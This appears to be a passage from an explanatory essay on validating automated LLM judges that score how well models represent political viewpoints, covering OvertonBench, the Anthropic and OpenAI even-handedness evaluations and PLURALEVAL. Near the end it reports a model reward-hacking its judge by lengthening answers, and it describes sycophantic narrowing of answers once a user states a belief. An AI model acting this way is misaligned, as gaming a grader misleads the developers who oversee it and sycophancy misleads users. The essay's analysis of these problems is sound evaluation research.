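| Model | Score from human ratings | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
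| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The judge overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet enough to move it from seventh place to first. The judge's ranking of all eight models has a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, or 0.68 without Claude. Part of the disagreement is noise in the human scores, since most of the models were too close to separate. Still, the judge's scores were off by about 0.05 on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst models. Its scores for Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could be just as far off.

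Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter and having people rate only the models that pass. A developer who kept the judge's top four of these eight models would have kept three of people's top four, but one who kept only the judge's top two would have kept just one of people's top two.

### A good ranking can hide a misjudged group

Even a judge that ranks models perfectly can be wrong about a particular group. In this invented example, a fifth of abortion opponents are secular, and all opponents rate three models' statements of their case from 1 to 5. The judge predicts the religious opponents' ratings exactly.

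| Model | Religious opponents | Secular opponents | Judge's prediction for secular opponents | Real overall average | Predicted overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.76 | 4.06 |
| B | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.32 | 3.30 |

The judge ranks the models correctly overall, and its overall averages are off by only about 0.15 points, but it reverses the secular opponents' ranking. A developer who relied on the judge would choose model A and think secular opponents liked it best, when they liked it least.

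Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether the judge's error differed between groups and found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, but a small but significant one by political party. However, coverage depends on opinion clusters, which can divide people within a party, and on whether a cluster's average reaches 4, so a small error can change the result. If a cluster's real average is 3.9 and the judge predicts 4.1, the view is wrongly counted as covered.

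### A judge trained on people's ratings

Training a judge for the task can help. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* first tested general-purpose models, which rated summaries under the same instructions as people. Their ratings had a correlation below 0.4 with people's ratings on every question. The researchers then trained a small language model on 3,600 sets of human ratings. It reads a question, a person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary on each of the study's four dimensions.

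The trained judge's predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained judge took about 0.03 seconds per prediction, while most of the general models took more than 8. Checking one summary against 1,000 opinions, one at a time, would take the trained judge about 30 seconds and most of the general models over two hours.

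The judge was weakest on representativeness, the dimension closest to endorsement. Its ranking of the five models that wrote the summaries matched the human ranking exactly on informativeness, but the correlation was only 0.60 on representativeness. A random ranking of five models would correlate at least that strongly with the human one about 18 percent of the time.

The study's finding that summaries represent unusual opinions less well is based on the judge's scores. Unusual opinions are rare in the judge's training data, so the finding may only reflect poor predictions of those people's ratings. Researchers could check this by asking a few hundred people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries themselves.

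### Changing the judge's question

A small change to a judge's instructions can change what a benchmark measures. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several perspectives in one answer, then tested them on OvertonBench's questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The benchmark's original judge predicts whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents her, and they believed that it often favours answers that take one side. They therefore instructed their judge not to mark an answer down merely for including other perspectives, and to give a 4 if "a clear matching perspective is present and sufficiently prominent".

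Their reason is good, since OvertonBench's participants may also have read the question in two ways. Under the new wording, an answer with a clear paragraph for each of three sides could get a 4 from all three. But the new question is whether a view appears in the text, and a view can appear prominently in a form its holders find unfair.

The altered scores are also easy to mistake for the originals. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.428 across all 60 questions, while DeepSeek V3, the best of the original eight, scored 0.417 from human ratings. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the small model represents more people. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and call theirs an adjusted setting. Comparisons within their own study are safer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when they only prompted it to give several perspectives, so the training probably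 did help by their measure.

Their judge also has less information, because it is given what a person wrote but not how she rated other answers. In OvertonBench's pilot, which used the original question, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.64 points when given both the written view and the ratings, and by 0.94 when given the written view alone. The participants' ratings can't be used to measure the altered judge's accuracy, because participants answered the original question.

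### Grading without holders

Anthropic wants people on each side to recognise and support Claude's descriptions of their views, but its November 2025 evaluation measures whether a model treats the two sides alike. The evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For instance, one asks about Democratic healthcare policies and the other about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments and whether the model refuses the requests.

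Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. The company checked the Claude grader against a GPT-5 grader, and the two agreed on 92 percent of pairs. Human graders had agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar evaluation.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. If each grader called 90 percent of pairs even-handed, roughly the six models' average score, they would agree on 82 percent of pairs even if they judged independently. Agreement on 92 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate.

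Even perfect agreement between graders wouldn't show that either side endorses the text. Suppose a model writes three polished paragraphs for abortion rights and three against, and the second set uses only secular arguments. Both graders would probably call the pair even-handed, because the rubric has them compare the answers with each other. But a churchgoer who opposes abortion would compare the second answer with what she believes, and she might not find her reasons in it at all.

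The lower agreement among people may be useful. Human graders with different politics can disagree because a text seems fair to one side and unfair to the other, which a test of endorsement needs to detect. The two models may agree more because they learned from much the same training data and make the same mistakes about a group.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar evaluation from a month earlier. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of the model that reasons before answering, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

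- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

By this measure, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

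Of the rubric's five faults, one-sidedness is the closest to poor coverage, but the rubric excuses it when the user asked for one side. A user who asks for the case against abortion should get only that case, but the rubric doesn't list as a fault stating it in a way that people who oppose abortion would reject.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few conversations are political. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

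### When a company's model grades its own fairness

One objection to both evaluations is that a model shouldn't grade its own fairness, because it may favour answers like its own and the company has an interest in the result.

Anthropic replies that other graders produced broadly similar results. Model-level even-handedness scores from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 graders had a correlation of 0.86, and the company published its prompts and grading instructions so others can repeat the test. Its own grader also placed two competitors slightly above Claude. This is fairly good evidence against simple favouritism.

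The choice of grader still mattered for Llama 4. Anthropic reports in an appendix that, on a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on that model. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer politely said only that the issue is complex, or when one side's case was clearly better argued. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Claude's judgment seems right, since a polite evasion doesn't state anyone's view, but a competitor's low score depended partly on how Anthropic's model applied the rubric.

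OpenAI's post compares only its own models, and the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also among the top scorers. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. This check can show that the grader applies the standard correctly, but not that conservatives or liberals accept it. Neither company's reply addresses the possibility that all the graders share a misconception about a group, which only members of that group can reveal.

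### Checking answers against real discussions

PLURALEVAL, the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, falls between the two kinds of judge because people supply the views and a model checks answers against them. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PLURALEVAL groups similar opinions from a discussion and has a model decide which groups an answer expresses.

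Using real discussions means that a developer's own list of views doesn't limit the test. But an answer can also contain views that nobody in the discussion expressed, so Wu and Bodhwani suggest pairing coverage with a second measure, validity. If $H$ is the set of views that people hold and $M$ the set in the model's answer, then

$$\text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose a discussion contains ten views and an answer expresses eight, six of which are among the ten. The answer's coverage is 0.6 and its validity is 0.75. Its other two views may be the model's inventions, or real views that nobody in that discussion mentioned.

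PLURALEVAL attributes the fall in coverage after a user reveals a belief to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model might give religious and secular arguments on both sides when a user asks about abortion without stating a view, then drop most of the arguments for the other side when she says she is against it.

That user's ratings might not show the problem. In the PARETO study, people gave their highest approval to text that argued their own side, so she may well prefer the narrower answer. Researchers should include prompts in which the user reveals a belief, and have people on the other side rate the answers too.

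A judge that only looks for a match can also miss unfair wording. It might match "Opponents think a fetus matters more than a woman" to a comment about the fetus's right to live, though many opponents of abortion would object to that wording. Researchers could ask people who hold each view to rate the sentences the judge counted as matches.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

Wu and Bodhwani say that researchers should validate automated judges against human assessments, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. The first step is to hold back some human ratings and see how well the judge predicts them. Researchers tested the deliberation judge on a random fifth of the rated examples, but six people had rated each summary, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with someone else's ratings. Holding back whole questions, opinion groups and models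 would be a stricter test than this random split. The researchers also ran a separate test on material from outside the training topics.

Researchers also need to know how well any judge could predict people's ratings, since someone may rate the same answer 4 today and 3 next month. If people's first and second ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.64, even a judge that knew their settled opinions perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with their ratings, the square root of 0.64. Researchers can estimate this limit by having some participants rate an answer twice. A judge should also beat a simple baseline, such as the average of a person's other ratings.

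The next step is to report the error for each group, including its direction. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ raters, the average error is

$$b_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} (\hat{r}_i - r_i)$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the judge's prediction for person $i$ and $r_i$ is her real rating. In the invented example, $b_g$ for secular opponents is 1.5 for model A's statement. The usual measure of error ignores signs, so it can't show whether the judge flatters a model or is merely imprecise.

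Small groups make this step difficult. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average error is accurate to within about 0.18 points with 100 raters, but only to within about 0.56 with ten. Ratings from ten secular opponents therefore can't show that a judge is reliable for that group.

Researchers can then subtract the judge's average error from its average prediction for a larger sample. Suppose the judge predicts an average of 4.2 for 2,000 secular opponents, and 100 of them also rate the statement. If the judge's predictions for those 100 were 0.6 too high on average, the corrected average is 3.6. The gain over using the 100 raters alone is modest. If real ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, then 100 raters plus the judge are about as informative as 178 raters alone, ignoring the small uncertainty in the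 average of the 2,000 predictions.

The correction applies only to the model that people rated. In the invented example, the judge's ratings for secular opponents were 1.5 points too high on model A but 0.1 too low on model C. OvertonBench's judge similarly overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and underrated GPT-4.1. Each new model therefore needs its own human ratings before anyone publishes a score for it.

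Fresh ratings matter even more if the developer trained the model to score well with an automated judge. Fu and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for matching reference perspectives but not for keeping its own distinct, its answers kept getting longer. They call this reward hacking, because the extra length raised the score without adding distinct perspectives. A model trained against a judge could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in the same way, and old human ratings wouldn't reveal it. If a developer can afford only 100 raters for a new model, most of them should come from the groups the judge misjudged in earlier checks.
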